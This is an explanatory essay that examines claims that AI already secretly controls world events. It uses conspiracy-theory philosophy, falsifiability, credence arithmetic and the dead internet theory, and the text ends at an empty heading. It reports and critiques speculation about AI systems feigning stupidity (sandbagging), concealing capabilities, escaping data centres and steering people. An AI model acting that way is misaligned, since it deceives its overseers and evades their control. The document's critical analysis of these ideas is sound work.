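# Claims that AI already secretly controls events: unfalsifiability, conspiracy theory and responsible credence

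## What is claimed when people say AI already rules in secret

Hidden AI rule is the idea that an artificial intelligence (AI), or several acting together, already determines major world events while governments, companies and the media only appear to be in control. People raise it on podcasts, forums and personal blogs, more often as a suspicion or a question than as a worked-out theory. As with many conspiracy theories, a believer can take the lack of evidence as a sign that the AI hides well. There are also milder claims, about secret AI projects or bots that pass for people, and some of those are plausible or even plainly true. People who discuss the subject tend to slide between the mild claims and the extreme one, so it helps to separate them first.

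The 3 July 2025 episode of the podcast *The Joe Rogan Experience* is a good example of the sliding. Rogan told Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who studies the risks of advanced AI, that if he were an AI he would hide his abilities. Gizmodo's *Joe Rogan’s Latest Episode Will Make You Question Everything About AI* quotes the start of Yampolskiy's reply: "We would not know. And some people think it's already happening." He then described systems that pretend to be dumber than they are, slowly become more useful and teach people to trust them, until people have surrendered control without ever voting on it.

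Yampolskiy claims less here than he seems to. "We would not know" is about the limits of our evidence, and he uses "some people think" to report an opinion without endorsing it. His next sentence, that the systems are smarter than they let us know, could be his own view or more of what some people think. Al-Sibai, in *Expert Says AI Systems May Be Hiding Their True Capabilities*, presented it as his own view, without the hedge, and described him as "pointing out" that AI systems are smarter than they let on.

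The question predates the podcast. People argued in a 2022 forum exchange about whether such an AI already existed, and others have since developed the question at more length. *14.1 Would we know if AGI is already born?*, a 2026 personal essay by silverjaanus, asks it about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term usually means a system that can match people across most intellectual work, but silverjaanus uses it for a conscious AI. The essay is included here as an example of the reasoning and is not an authority on AI. silverjaanus argues that a newborn AGI would stay quiet until it no longer depended on any data centre, company or government, and that if it did this well, it would leave no traces that people would recognise. silverjaanus concedes that most engineers think an AI could not leave its data centre unnoticed, but replies that a being a thousand times smarter than us might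 find a way out that nobody has thought of. The essay also repeats the speculation that an awakened machine makes silly mistakes on purpose to look less intelligent than it is, as when ChatGPT failed to count the r's in "strawberry". In this account, the AGI may also be quietly nudging people into building the data centres it needs.

Some people go further than Rogan and silverjaanus and claim that an AI runs the world. A guide to internet conspiracy theories in the Winter 2025 edition of New Humanist describes people who believe that an entity like Skynet, the machine intelligence that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, controls the internet and through it everyone who uses it.

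### The dead internet theory

That belief developed alongside the better-known dead internet theory, which holds that most of what looks like human activity online comes from machines. According to The Week's *What is the dead internet theory?*, versions of the theory had circulated on forums such as 4chan since the late 2010s. It got its name and standard text in January 2021, according to Futurism's *Bots on Bots*, when a user called IlluminatiPirate started a thread on the forum Agora Road's Macintosh Cafe titled "Dead Internet Theory: Most of the Internet is Fake". The thread dated the internet's death to 2016 or early 2017. That September, Tiffany (2021) introduced the theory to readers of The Atlantic in *The ‘Dead-Internet Theory’ Is Wrong but Feels True*, using the example of several Twitter accounts that had posted nearly identical messages about hating texting. One of those posts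 had received more than 48,000 likes.

The dead internet theory has a conspiratorial part and a measurable part. The conspiratorial part is that someone has deliberately replaced human activity online to manipulate the population. IlluminatiPirate accused the United States government of using AI to deceive the whole world, and other believers suspect companies that want to sell things. In this original form, people are in charge and AI is their tool. Later variants put AI in charge. In one of them, society has already collapsed, and some entity, possibly an AI, keeps everyone online so that they don't notice. A writer in The New Atlantis attributes the theory's appeal to a gut instinct that an impersonal, manipulative force could be hiding behind the accounts we take for people. That instinct can easily lead to belief in an AI with plans of its own.

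Boing Boing's *The weird new conspiracy theory that the Internet has been dead* (2021) argued early on that ordinary commercial greed, operating in the open, explains the junk. Such content can appear without anyone directing it from above. For example, New Humanist reports that since X began paying verified users a share of advertising revenue, opportunists have connected language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) to paid accounts to churn out posts that attract engagement.

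The measurable part is how much online text and traffic machines produce. The most careful estimate for text comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of the crawlable web, dated from January 2019 to August 2026. They ran one AI-text detector on all the pages and a second on the English ones. Detectors miss some machine text and flag some human text, so the researchers estimated how often each one errs, by language among other things, and corrected for it. They found that about 24 per cent of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share has been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year in the two years before.

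A quarter of the web is a large share but not "most", and the figure includes pages that a person wrote and then tidied up with a chatbot. The share of machine text was 11.6 per cent on the few hundred best-connected domains, such as those of Wikimedia and the European Union, and 27.5 per cent on the least connected. The two least connected tiers, which include sites like those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a Louisville dog-walking service, account for almost 79 per cent of the growth since December 2021.

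If the same data are taken at face value, the 2021 thread was wrong about text when it appeared, since the estimated share of machine text before 2022 is close to zero. But Visokay and colleagues calibrate their detectors partly on pages from before 2022, on the sensible assumption that very few of those pages contained machine text. Someone who thinks a secret language model was already writing the web in 2019 will reject that assumption, and nothing in the study could change their mind.

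Estimates of bot traffic are higher and harder to interpret. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, an internet security company used by millions of websites, traced 57.5 per cent of webpage requests to bots in June 2026. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) puts the automated share of all web traffic at just over 53 per cent for 2025, up from 51 per cent in 2024. Imperva sells protection against bots, so it has an interest in reporting a high figure. It also counted about 52 per cent in 2016, years before ChatGPT, so a bot majority need not be due to recent AI. There is no standard way to measure bot traffic, as an analyst told Osmonbekov.

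Thubron (2026), in *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet*, points out that Cloudflare counts requests, not people, attention or time spent, and repeats an example from Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince. A person shopping for a camera might visit five websites, while an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on someone's behalf, could visit 5,000 for the same purchase. The flyingpenguin blog post *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump* also objects that Prince picked the count for web pages alone, when Cloudflare's count of all traffic is still about two-thirds human. Prince himself told NBC News that he thinks the theory is wrong, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

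### Four claims of increasing strength

These stories mix four claims, which form a rough ladder from modest to extreme:

1. Secret capability: an AI more able than any known one exists, and its makers, or the AI itself, conceal it.
2. Hidden AI influence: AI systems secretly affect some particular events, without ruling.
3. Hidden AI rule, leaky version: AI already determines major events, and it would probably leave some trace that people could find.
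4. Hidden AI rule, total concealment version: AI already determines major events and is so able that it leaves no trace anyone could find.

Rogan's remark is about secret capability. The conspiratorial part of the dead internet theory is about hidden AI influence on an enormous scale, directed by people. The Skynet story is about hidden AI rule, and its believers don't seem to specify which version they mean. silverjaanus begins with secret capability, moves to hidden influence once the AGI starts nudging people, and assumes throughout that the AGI leaves no trace, as it would under total concealment.

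The claims also depend on one another, which limits what a person can consistently believe. An AI that secretly ruled the world would presumably have to be more capable than any public system, so hidden AI rule cannot be more probable than secret capability. Hidden influence, by contrast, requires only an ordinary model whose role nobody discloses. New Humanist recounts that in August 2025 a picture spread across several platforms that seemed to show European leaders waiting glumly outside the Oval Office. An AI had generated it, presumably for someone who wanted Europe to look weak. A person can accept this as a small case of hidden AI influence without believing that an AI governs the world.

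### Credence and the strength of evidence

Three terms make it easier to discuss how much to believe each claim. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A prior is a credence held before taking a given piece of evidence into account. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the evidence favours a hypothesis. It is the evidence's probability if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

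A smoke alarm shows how they fit together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a fire in your kitchen on a given evening is 1 in 1,000. That is your prior. The alarm sounds on 95 per cent of evenings with a fire and on 1 per cent of evenings without one, mostly because of toast. So the likelihood ratio of the alarm is 0.95 divided by 0.01, or 95. To update, write the prior as odds, 1 to 999, and multiply by the ratio:

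prior odds × likelihood ratio = new odds

1/999 × 95 = 95/999

Odds of 95 to 999 correspond to a credence of 95/1,094, or about 0.09. It is certainly worth getting up to look, but the cause is probably toast. Strong evidence for something very improbable can still leave it improbable. If the alarm sounded just as often without a fire as with one, the ratio would be 1 and you would have no reason to change your credence.

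A machine pretending to be stupid might well miscount the letters in "strawberry". But an ordinary language model would too, because it processes text in chunks that often span several letters. The mistake is about as probable either way, so the likelihood ratio is roughly 1. For evidence of pretence, silverjaanus would need a kind of mistake that a pretending machine makes and a truly limited one doesn't. Researchers look for such differences when they test for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test of ability.

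The dead internet figures are no better as evidence of a secret ruler. They are excellent evidence that machine text and bot traffic are common, but cheap writing tools and advertising money would fill the web with machine text anyway. If anything, the pattern counts slightly against a plan to steer the public, because anything trying to do that would have little reason to concentrate on the least-visited parts of the web and go easy on the most prominent sites. (This is a weak point, since links are only a stand-in for readers.) Osmonbekov nonetheless writes that an idea once dismissed as a fringe conspiracy "has become a measurable fact", although Cloudflare measured only requests, not anybody's intentions. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was more careful in September 2025. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that he had never taken the theory that seriously,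 but that there now seemed to be a lot of Twitter accounts run by language models. This supports the claim that there are many such accounts, but not that they are under common control.

People stretch evidence of secrecy in the same way. *Risk Spectrum for Undisclosed AGI Development and Deployment* (Blindfayth, 2025), a post that the forum LessWrong rejected as probably machine-written, argues that an AGI could emerge in secret because developers rarely have to disclose what they are training and because states have hidden large projects before, such as the Manhattan Project. Those are fair reasons to take secret capability seriously, but a company can keep a model secret far more easily than a model can secretly run a government. The post then lists six scenarios, several of which have the hidden AI influencing world events, and gives each a probability with almost no support, from about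 5 per cent for an AI that emerges with no human planning to 35–40 per cent for a company that keeps its AGI to itself. The figures add up to between 90 and 115 per cent. If each is the chance that its scenario happens, and the scenarios don't overlap, they leave at most a 10 per cent chance that nobody hides an AGI. If they are instead shares of the cases in which somebody does, Blindfayth never estimates how likely such a case is.

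### Dependence without a hidden ruler

Another claim is that people and institutions may drift into dependence on AI, handing over one decision after another because the software is convenient or cheap. This sounds like hidden AI rule but differs from it because no hidden agent directs the process. Yampolskiy described something close to this on the same podcast. Smartphone owners no longer memorise phone numbers, and he expects people to hand over more and more of their thinking in the same way, until a person becomes a "biological bottleneck" whom the system shuts out of decisions. His account mixes the two claims, though, because his AI also "can teach us to rely on it", which implies a scheming agent.

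Drift also needs no concealment. Observer's *Matthew Prince Wants Cloudflare to Gatekeep the Agentic Web* (2026) reports that Cloudflare cut its staff from 5,483 at the end of March 2026 to about 4,700 at the end of June, and that Prince openly described this as rebuilding the company around an "agentic A.I.-first operating model". Thousands of such decisions could, in principle, add up to a world in which officials and managers sign whatever the software recommends, which might look much like hidden AI rule from the outside. But there would be no hidden ruler, since the many systems involved would not be acting together, and staffing plans and purchase orders would record much of how it happened.

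## Whether hidden AI rule counts as a conspiracy theory

Unlike a society's drift into dependence on AI, hidden AI rule would mean that something is secretly in charge, which makes the idea sound like a conspiracy theory. People use that phrase in two quite different senses, and only one implies that the claim is weak.

Most philosophers prefer a neutral sense of "conspiracy theory". Keeley (1999), in *Of Conspiracy Theories*, defines it as an explanation of a historical event in which a relatively small group of people, acting in secret, played a significant part in causing the event. This leaves open whether the explanation is true. The accepted account of Watergate, in which President Nixon's associates covered up their part in a burglary, is a conspiracy theory in this sense. The thinnest definition counts any theory that involves a conspiracy, so even the explanation of a surprise party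 qualifies, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* points out.

In everyday speech, "conspiracy theory" is closer to an insult. Boudry (2022), in *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories*, cites a study by Napolitano and Reuter, who concluded that the ordinary concept implies something is wrong with the grounds for the belief. People who think NASA faked the moon landing don't call their own view a conspiracy theory, because they think it is true. Boudry also defines the term pejoratively. He thinks bad conspiracy theories typically need "preternaturally smart" conspirators, and that the evidence fits many rival plots equally well.

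Calling hidden AI rule a conspiracy theory is a criticism only in the pejorative sense of the term, which implies that the claim is badly supported. A critic who uses the term that way still has to show that it is.

### Can a single AI conspire?

Hidden AI rule does not always fit Keeley's definition, which requires a group. He remarks that "a conspiracy of one is no conspiracy at all". If one AI ran the world and had duped every president and chief executive, it would be acting alone. If some of them knew they were fronts for the AI, there would be a conspiracy in the ordinary sense, with human members who could reveal it.

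Copies of the same model are a harder case. A company can run a thousand of them at once, and whether they form a group seems to depend on whether they could disagree. They are more like a group if they see different information, exchange messages and might refuse to go along, and more like a single agent if they share one plan and never have to persuade each other. People already talk about AI systems conspiring without settling this question. For example, Hedges, in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, describes the more than 1,000 AI systems involved in the July 2026 cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as "colluding in secret".

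The classification matters because a standard objection to large conspiracies is that too many people would have to keep quiet. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, simulations by Grimes suggest that conspiracies of 1,000 or more agents are unlikely to stay secret. The philosopher M R. X. Dentith replies that only a few people in any institution need to be involved. The objection is much weaker against a lone AI, or against copies that have no reason to betray each other. A believer can fairly say that hidden AI rule avoids this problem because it is not a normal conspiracy.

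Keeley's word "persons" is easier to deal with, because other philosophers speak of agents who intend an event and keep their intentions secret, and an AI could be such an agent without being a person. But it would need intentions, so if a system that picks videos to maximise viewing time happened to swing an election, that would not be a conspiracy on any of these definitions.

Hidden AI rule is secret by definition. Keeley says conspirators need secrecy because they are not omnipotent, and other people would obstruct them if they acted openly. But an AI strong enough to determine major events against any opposition would have little to fear from exposure. If it does need to hide, people could still stop it. silverjaanus's newborn AGI stays quiet until it no longer depends on anyone's data centre, which is a good reason to hide before taking power but not afterwards. An AI in power might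 still hide because people are easier to govern when they think they are in charge, but that is an extra assumption, and it makes the AI's power depend on our ignorance.

Some definitions of a conspiracy theory also require bad intent, which usefully excludes harmless secret plans such as surprise parties. The claim that an AI secretly rules doesn't specify the AI's motives. An AI that secretly prevented wars would count as a hidden ruler, although many people would say that governing them without their knowledge was itself wrong.

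Keeley adds that the unwarranted conspiracy theories he is concerned with contradict an official or "obvious" account. The theory of hidden AI rule contradicts the usual account of nearly every major election, war and budget, rather than of a single event like the Kennedy assassination. A critic can't settle the matter by citing the authorities, because the believer thinks they are dupes or fronts.

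People who claim that AI secretly rules usually don't use the claim to explain any particular event. Rogan, for example, didn't name a war or a law and argue that an AI was the best explanation for it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Steve Clarke thinks some conspiracy theories are only "proto-theories", too undeveloped to count as theories. That seems to describe most talk about hidden AI rule.

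### Popper's objection and superhuman planning

The best-known general argument against conspiracy theories comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, in *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. Popper criticized "the conspiracy theory of society", the view that you explain a social phenomenon by finding the people who wanted and planned it. He accepted that conspiracies are common, but *Conspiracy, Censorship, and the Public Sphere* (2021) recounts that he was struck by how seldom they succeed, because conspirators are as fallible as the rest of us. He thought social science should explain the results that nobody intended. For example, when thousands of drivers take the same shortcut to avoid a traffic jam, they create a new jam that nobody planned. A drift into dependence on AI would happen in much the same way.

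Pigden (1995), in *Popper Revisited, or What Is Wrong with Conspiracy Theories?*, agrees with Popper that the conspiracy theory of society is false but says that no sane person believes it. As Popper describes it, every social phenomenon comes from a plot, and plotters get the results they planned without needing any other resources. Real conspiracy theorists claim less than this. Pigden notes that even people who believed in a Jewish world conspiracy thought it needed influential members and banks. A few poor and friendless old men plotting in a Brooklyn bar would achieve little. Politicians who see plots everywhere also try to foil them, so they must think that plots can fail. Popper's argument therefore does not refute someone who suspects a particular plot behind a particular event.

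*Pigden Revisited, or In Defence of Popper's Critique of the Conspiracy Theory* (2022) argues that Popper was criticising an approach to social science that stops once it has found somebody's intentions, not belief in conspiracy theories of this kind. If that's right, Popper and Pigden disagree less than their readers have supposed.

Hidden AI rule, however, comes close to the theory that Pigden says nobody holds. To rule, the AI must determine major events and succeed nearly every time. Popper thought that people who believed in all-powerful plotters had put powerful men in the place of Homer's gods, and believers in hidden AI rule replace those men with something rather like a god. Pigden's defence doesn't cover hidden AI rule, though it does cover hidden AI influence, since someone can suspect that an AI secretly affected one event without thinking that it controls the rest.

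One could reply that Popper was talking about human planners, and that a superhuman AI might not make our mistakes. I think this answers part of the objection, because a better planner would fail less often through forgetfulness, poor reasoning or quarrels among the plotters.

Other plans fail because of how millions of people react to them, because rivals interfere, or by chance. Intelligence helps less with these problems. A believer might say that the AI can keep correcting its plans without foreseeing everything. But the believer still has to explain how the AI gets parliaments and armies to do what it wants, and each correction gives people another chance to notice. If there were several secret AIs with different aims, they could also frustrate one another's plans. Pigden points out that Homer's gods did this, so the outcome at Troy was not always what either side wanted.

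Superhuman planning also has to be probable in its own right. If only a superhuman planner could rule in secret, then:

credence in hidden AI rule = credence that such a planner exists × credence that it rules, if it exists

Popper's objection could fail if a superhuman AI were much better than a human group at ruling the world undetected, but that possibility gives you no reason to think such an AI exists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that you give a human group a one-in-a-million chance of ruling undetected and a superhuman AI a one-in-two chance. If your credence that such an AI exists today is 1 in 10,000, your credence that it secretly rules is only 1 in 20,000. Inferring that the AI exists from its hidden rule, then using the AI to explain that rule, would be circular.

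Boudry would treat the superhuman planner as a warning sign, because in his account conspiracy theories tend to acquire such figures over time. Someone who suspects that Lee Harvey Oswald shot Kennedy on another person's orders needs to assume only a small plot. When the official inquiry finds no plot, the believer concludes that the inquiry was part of it and that the plotters were more powerful than they first seemed. Believers in hidden AI rule start with a superhuman conspirator instead of adding one to explain away missing evidence. They also have a better reason to propose one, since companies are openly trying to build machines that outthink people. That makes the idea less arbitrary than most theories about all-powerful plotters, but it is far from evidence that one of these machines is in charge.

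### Should the label lower your credence?

Philosophers disagree about whether a theory deserves suspicion just for being a conspiracy theory. Generalists think conspiracy theories are suspect as a class. Particularists think you have to judge each one on its own evidence.

The particularists' best argument starts from the many real conspiracies in history. Dentith, in *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence*, repeats Pigden's argument that everyone is a conspiracy theorist about something. If you trust historians and journalists, you believe in the conspiracies they report, and if you think they are all lying, you believe in a conspiracy to deceive you. Dentith adds that the supposed vices of conspiracy theorists are common elsewhere, since historians also select their evidence and official theories also leave some facts unexplained. An official account is also not always the better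 one. When Kim Jong Nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, died of poisoning with the nerve agent VX, the country's government maintained that he had died of a heart attack and called reports to the contrary a conspiracy against the country.

Particularists also warn that powerful people can use the label to dismiss true accusations. Pigden's example is a trial in New South Wales over *Spycatcher*, a former British intelligence officer's memoir. The lawyer Malcolm Turnbull suggested to Sir Robert Armstrong, the British Cabinet Secretary, that the government had agreed to let a friendly writer publish an earlier book of secrets. Armstrong answered, "It is a very ingenious conspiracy theory and it is quite untrue." Pigden thinks there probably was such an agreement. An AI company could give the same answer if an employee accused it of concealing a powerful model. The accusation would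 be a conspiracy theory in the neutral sense, but it could still be true.

Most of this does not undermine Boudry's moderate generalism, since he agrees that it would be irrational to reject every theory about a conspiracy. But he argues that the theories people commonly call conspiracy theories share a recipe that works for any event, whatever the evidence. You treat the official account as a cover story, collect its loose ends, pick somebody who benefits, and attribute any missing evidence to the plotters' skill. Because the recipe works with any culprit, it gives you no reason to prefer one culprit to another.

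The claim of hidden AI rule does badly on this test, because the usual evidence fits just as well if the ruler is a group of aliens, a secret society or a different AI. A secret society could even have ordered the odd chatbot mistakes that might seem to point to a machine. A believer could answer this objection by finding evidence that would be likely under an AI ruler but unlikely under other rulers or none.

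A particularist need not find hidden AI rule much more credible than a generalist does. Dentith thinks people underestimate how often conspiracies occur, and so begin with priors that are too low. But Watergate and the *Spycatcher* affair were limited plots by people with known jobs and means. Such cases are good reasons to take secret capability and hidden AI influence seriously, and can raise your prior for both, but they barely change the prior for a ruler of the whole world, since history offers no confirmed example of one.

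### Who else gets called a conspiracy theorist

People on several sides of the argument about AI now accuse each other of conspiracy thinking. In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, an essay for MIT Technology Review, Heaven (2025) applies the label to AGI itself. He calls a machine that is smarter than humans and can do everything "a dream, unmoored from reality", and sees parallels between belief in it and conspiracy thinking. The Genetic Literacy Project published an excerpt the next month as *The fear that AI machines will soon be smarter than humans* (2025). The full headline calls that fear one more conspiracy theory, which turns an argument about parallels into a flat dismissal.

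AGI isn't a conspiracy theory in Keeley's sense, because it is a forecast about technology and the companies that pursue it say so in public. Heaven is right that some people have an unshakeable faith in AGI's arrival, and people can go on believing a prophecy with no fixed date however often they are disappointed. If Heaven is also right that no such machine is possible, hidden AI rule is probably false too, since the ruler would need most of the same abilities. In that case the limits of machines would refute it, and calling it a conspiracy theory would add nothing to the argument.

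Benjamin Dow, who studies belief in conspiracy theories at Southern Methodist University, worries about a different group. His November article in The Skeptic, *Don't let reasonable fear about AI's harms slip into another form of conspiracy theories* (2026), defines a conspiracy theory as an explanation that relies on a secret plot by powerful actors with malevolent ends. Dow accepts that organisations sometimes do plot and conceal. He thinks the trouble starts when people will consider no explanation except a plot, especially if they treat contrary evidence as further proof. His example is the belief that companies are developing AI to destroy jobs so that citizens will depend on a universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment from the state to everyone.

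Mother Jones' *Tech billionaires want Christians to believe in AI* (2026) reports that the psychologist Geoffrey Miller told an executive at a conservative conference that the AI industry wants mass unemployment and plans "UBI-based communism". Dow is right that a reasonable worry about jobs doesn't establish a plan to cause dependence. But Miller said that the industry "explicitly" wants unemployment, and an openly stated aim isn't secret. The plotters in this story are also human, so disproving it wouldn't disprove the claim that AI secretly rules.

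Dow also reports that Donald Trump called warnings about rogue AI a "hoax" and described efforts to restrict AI and data centres as a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit China. American restrictions could help a foreign competitor, but that doesn't show that anyone plotted to help China, and Dow notes that Trump offered no evidence of a plot. By Keeley's definition, Trump was himself proposing a conspiracy theory. The warnings he dismissed may be sound or unsound, but most of them concern what AI might do, while hidden AI rule is a claim about what it is already doing.

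Other critics explain why such beliefs are attractive. In RAND's *The AI Conspiracy Theories Are Coming* (2023), the behavioural scientist Douglas Yeung predicted that AI would attract conspiracy theories because people can't see how it reaches its answers and distrust the elites who develop it. Dow adds that conspiracy theories meet a need for certainty, control and belonging. Both explanations are plausible, and they are good reasons to check your own motives if you find hidden AI rule appealing, but people can believe something true for bad reasons. Yeung ends his commentary by joking that a self-aware AI might one day act on its own and prove the believers right.

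## Unfalsifiable and self-sealing theories

Critics of the claim that AI secretly controls events often object that nothing could prove it wrong. Philosophers call a theory unfalsifiable when no possible observation would conflict with it, and self-sealing when its defenders explain away contrary evidence as part of the plot. Both terms are criticisms, but many respectable theories have survived evidence that seemed to refute them, and some of those theories were true.

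### Popper's test

Karl Popper, the critic of the "conspiracy theory of society", is better known for the idea of falsifiability, which holds that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. One of his examples was Einstein's theory of gravity, which predicted that the Sun would bend starlight by a definite amount. If astronomers had found no bending during the eclipse of 1919, the theory would have been in serious trouble. His contrasting example was the psychology of Alfred Adler, who traced behaviour to feelings of inferiority. Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save the child. An Adlerian could say that both men felt inferior and needed to prove that they dared to act. A theory that fits both cases equally well gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

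Failing Popper's test is not enough to show that a claim is false. The claim that a lost gold coin is buried somewhere in England is almost certainly true, and one lucky dig could confirm it, but no number of empty holes would refute it. Similarly, the claim of secret capability is fairly plausible, and a single leaked document might establish it, but in practice nobody can refute it, because nobody can search every data centre on Earth for a concealed AI.

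Good theories can also survive apparent refutations. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that astronomers had calculated using Newton's laws. They had also assumed that they knew every planet pulling on it. This was an auxiliary hypothesis, an assumption that links a theory to what you should observe. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept Newton's laws, dropped the assumption and worked out where an unknown planet would have to be. In 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of Le Verrier's position.

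The physicist Pierre Duhem and later the philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that any theory can be tested only together with its auxiliary hypotheses, a view now called the Duhem-Quine thesis. A failed prediction shows that the theory or at least one auxiliary hypothesis is wrong, but not which, so you can always keep the theory and blame an auxiliary hypothesis.

People can use the same escape to protect a bad theory. Gershman (2018) contrasts the discovery of Neptune with the attempt to save the ether, the invisible medium through which light was thought to travel. When Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's experiments seemed to contradict the theory, George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz proposed that the ether had electrical effects of exactly the size needed to explain the results. Physicists eventually gave up on the ether anyway. Popper's rule was to accept a new auxiliary hypothesis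 only if it makes the theory easier to test. The hypothesis of an unknown planet easily met this rule, because astronomers could look for the planet at its predicted position.

### When somebody obstructs the investigation

Keeley wrote in 1999 that, as far as he knew, conspiracy theories were the only theories whose defenders treat evidence against them as evidence in their favour. The more evidence the authorities produce for the official story, the more they seem to a believer to want us to accept it.

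Keeley then partly defends the believers. Scientists study things that don't try to avoid detection. He asks us to imagine that neutrinos, which are already hard to detect, did try. Conspiracy theorists think they face that kind of problem, and sometimes they are right. In the Iran-Contra affair, Reagan administration officials secretly sold weapons to Iran and used the proceeds to fund Nicaraguan rebels, despite a ban by Congress. There, as in Watergate, the people under investigation had the motive and the means to mislead investigators. Keeley thinks that anyone who strictly applied falsifiability would have dropped both theories too early, perhaps leaving the conspiracies undiscovered. He concludes that the test is reasonable only when we have no reason to think that powerful agents are steering us away from the truth. He thinks the real problem with bad conspiracy theories is that they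 require ever-wider distrust.

This is a good argument for patience, but a weaker defence of theories that nothing could refute. The early suspicions about Watergate were always refutable. A $25,000 cheque intended for Nixon's re-election campaign had ended up in a burglar's bank account, and investigators could have found an innocent explanation for it, but didn't. The case shows that a suspect's denial is poor evidence, which a falsificationist can easily accept.

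Keeley's exception also requires some reason to believe that powerful agents are interfering. The burglars and the money gave the Watergate reporters such a reason. Someone who believes in hidden AI rule usually has no independent sign of interference and infers it from the hidden AI's existence, which is what is in dispute.

### Is the fault in the believer or in the theory?

Napolitano thinks that Keeley excuses too much. Napolitano (2021), in *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation*, uses the term "conspiracy theory" for a way of holding a belief. On this account, a belief in a conspiracy is self-insulated if the believer uses the conspiracy to dismiss any contrary evidence that they could meet in normal circumstances. (Evidence from time travel or mind-reading doesn't count as normal.) If C is the conspiracy and E is any such evidence, then for this believer:

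P(C | E) = P(C)

The left side is the credence in C after learning E, and the right side is the credence before. The two are equal, so learning E has not changed the credence in C.

Two people can therefore hold the same belief even though only one of them is at fault. Napolitano imagines someone who thinks that acupuncture cures most common diseases and that drug companies are hiding this. If that person becomes less confident when acupuncture fails to cure their flu, the belief isn't self-insulated.

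Napolitano considers two ways in which it might be rational to ignore all contrary evidence. One is to be certain that the secret plot exists, which nobody can rationally be. The other is for the evidence to be irrelevant because it is equally probable with or without the plot (a likelihood ratio of 1). She argues that this can hold for all possible evidence only if the theory is too vague to predict anything. For example, the claim that the 9/11 attacks were part of a conspiracy by people who are hiding the truth is compatible with any finding because it specifies no culprits or method. The claim that government officials had the explosive nano-thermite planted in the towers' steel beams predicts explosive residue, so the lack of enough residue counts against it. A believer who rewrites the specific claim after each failure is only protecting it from the evidence.

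Napolitano allows that distrust of a source can be reasonable. Her example is Anna, who believes that vaccines cause autism and that drug companies are covering it up. If Anna already had independent reasons to distrust doctors and journalists, she may be rational to ignore what they say about vaccines. If she starts to distrust them only because they contradict her, she is using the conspiracy theory to dismiss the evidence against it. Someone who believes that AI secretly rules could ask whether they distrusted AI researchers before those researchers told them that no AI was in charge.

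Boudry puts more of the blame on the theory. Scientists call a defence of a theory ad hoc when somebody invented it only to save the theory. Boudry argues that the usual defence of a conspiracy theory is not ad hoc, because you would expect plotters to hide the evidence. He thinks this makes such theories more dangerous. Borrowing an image from the philosopher Stephen Law, he compares them to black holes, because once you credit the plotters with enough cunning and power, no possible evidence can get you out.

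Boudry and Napolitano disagree less than they seem to about whether these rescues are ad hoc. A plot naturally implies that the plotters will hide some evidence, but not that they bribed a particular coroner. A believer who alleges the bribe only because of what the coroner found is making an ad hoc excuse.

Boudry's recipe for making a conspiracy theory about any event works even when the official account already involves a conspiracy. You can claim that the known plot was staged to hide a deeper one. Some people believe that Nixon was innocent and that his enemies staged Watergate to remove him. You could also claim that the real plotters let Watergate come out so that people would think big plots always fail. You can then dismiss anyone who objects as a dupe or a paid stooge.

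Because the recipe always works, people's suspicion of a plot is almost no evidence that there was one. Believers also disagree about who did it. In a 2013 Gallup poll cited by Boudry, 61 per cent of Americans said that Lee Harvey Oswald did not act alone in killing Kennedy, but 13 per cent blamed the Mafia, 13 per cent the federal government, 7 per cent the CIA and 5 per cent Cuba and Fidel Castro, with smaller groups blaming others. Boudry expects independent evidence of a real conspiracy to point increasingly to the same people.

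His rule of thumb is to abandon a conspiracy theory when only preternaturally intelligent and powerful conspirators could save it from refutation. Both critics sound like generalists. Boudry and Napolitano (2023) acknowledge that people might call them that in a broad sense, but say they now have doubts about that sense.

### Three senses of "self-sealing"

Particularists reply that these critics use "self-sealing" in three senses. In the first, believers resist contrary evidence to some degree, as nearly everyone does, scientists included. In the second, they refuse in practice to let anything count against the theory. In the third, they could in principle explain away any evidence, but by the Duhem-Quine thesis this is true of every theory. Only the second is a fault, and particularists complain that critics have little besides anecdotes to show that most conspiracy theorists do this. Napolitano,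 for example, appeals to a frustration familiar to "anyone who has ever met a conspiracy theorist". A believer could make the same complaint about sceptics who refuse to consider how often officials have lied.

There is also some experimental evidence against the stereotype. The psychologist Thomas Costello and his colleagues reported in 2024 that short, evidence-based conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent. The effect lasted, and it appeared even in people with deeply entrenched beliefs. An average can hide some people who didn't move at all, and a fall of 20 per cent leaves most of the belief in place. Still, the result is hard to square with the idea that believers in general are immune to evidence. (It may not impress people who think that an AI secretly rules, since an AI did the persuading.)

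Napolitano can accept most of this. Her definition covers only people who insulate their beliefs, and she says that empirical research is needed to find out how many believers in the familiar theories do so. The particularist reply is a stronger objection to casual claims that no conspiracy theorist can be persuaded.

Particularists also deny that equal compatibility with the evidence makes Boudry's rival plots equally well supported. Two theories can fit the same facts and still have different priors. We know that companies build AIs and have no comparable evidence of aliens on Earth, so it is reasonable to find a secret AI ruler less improbable than a secret alien one. But the believer is then choosing between the two entirely on priors.

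### Telling a good rescue from a bad one

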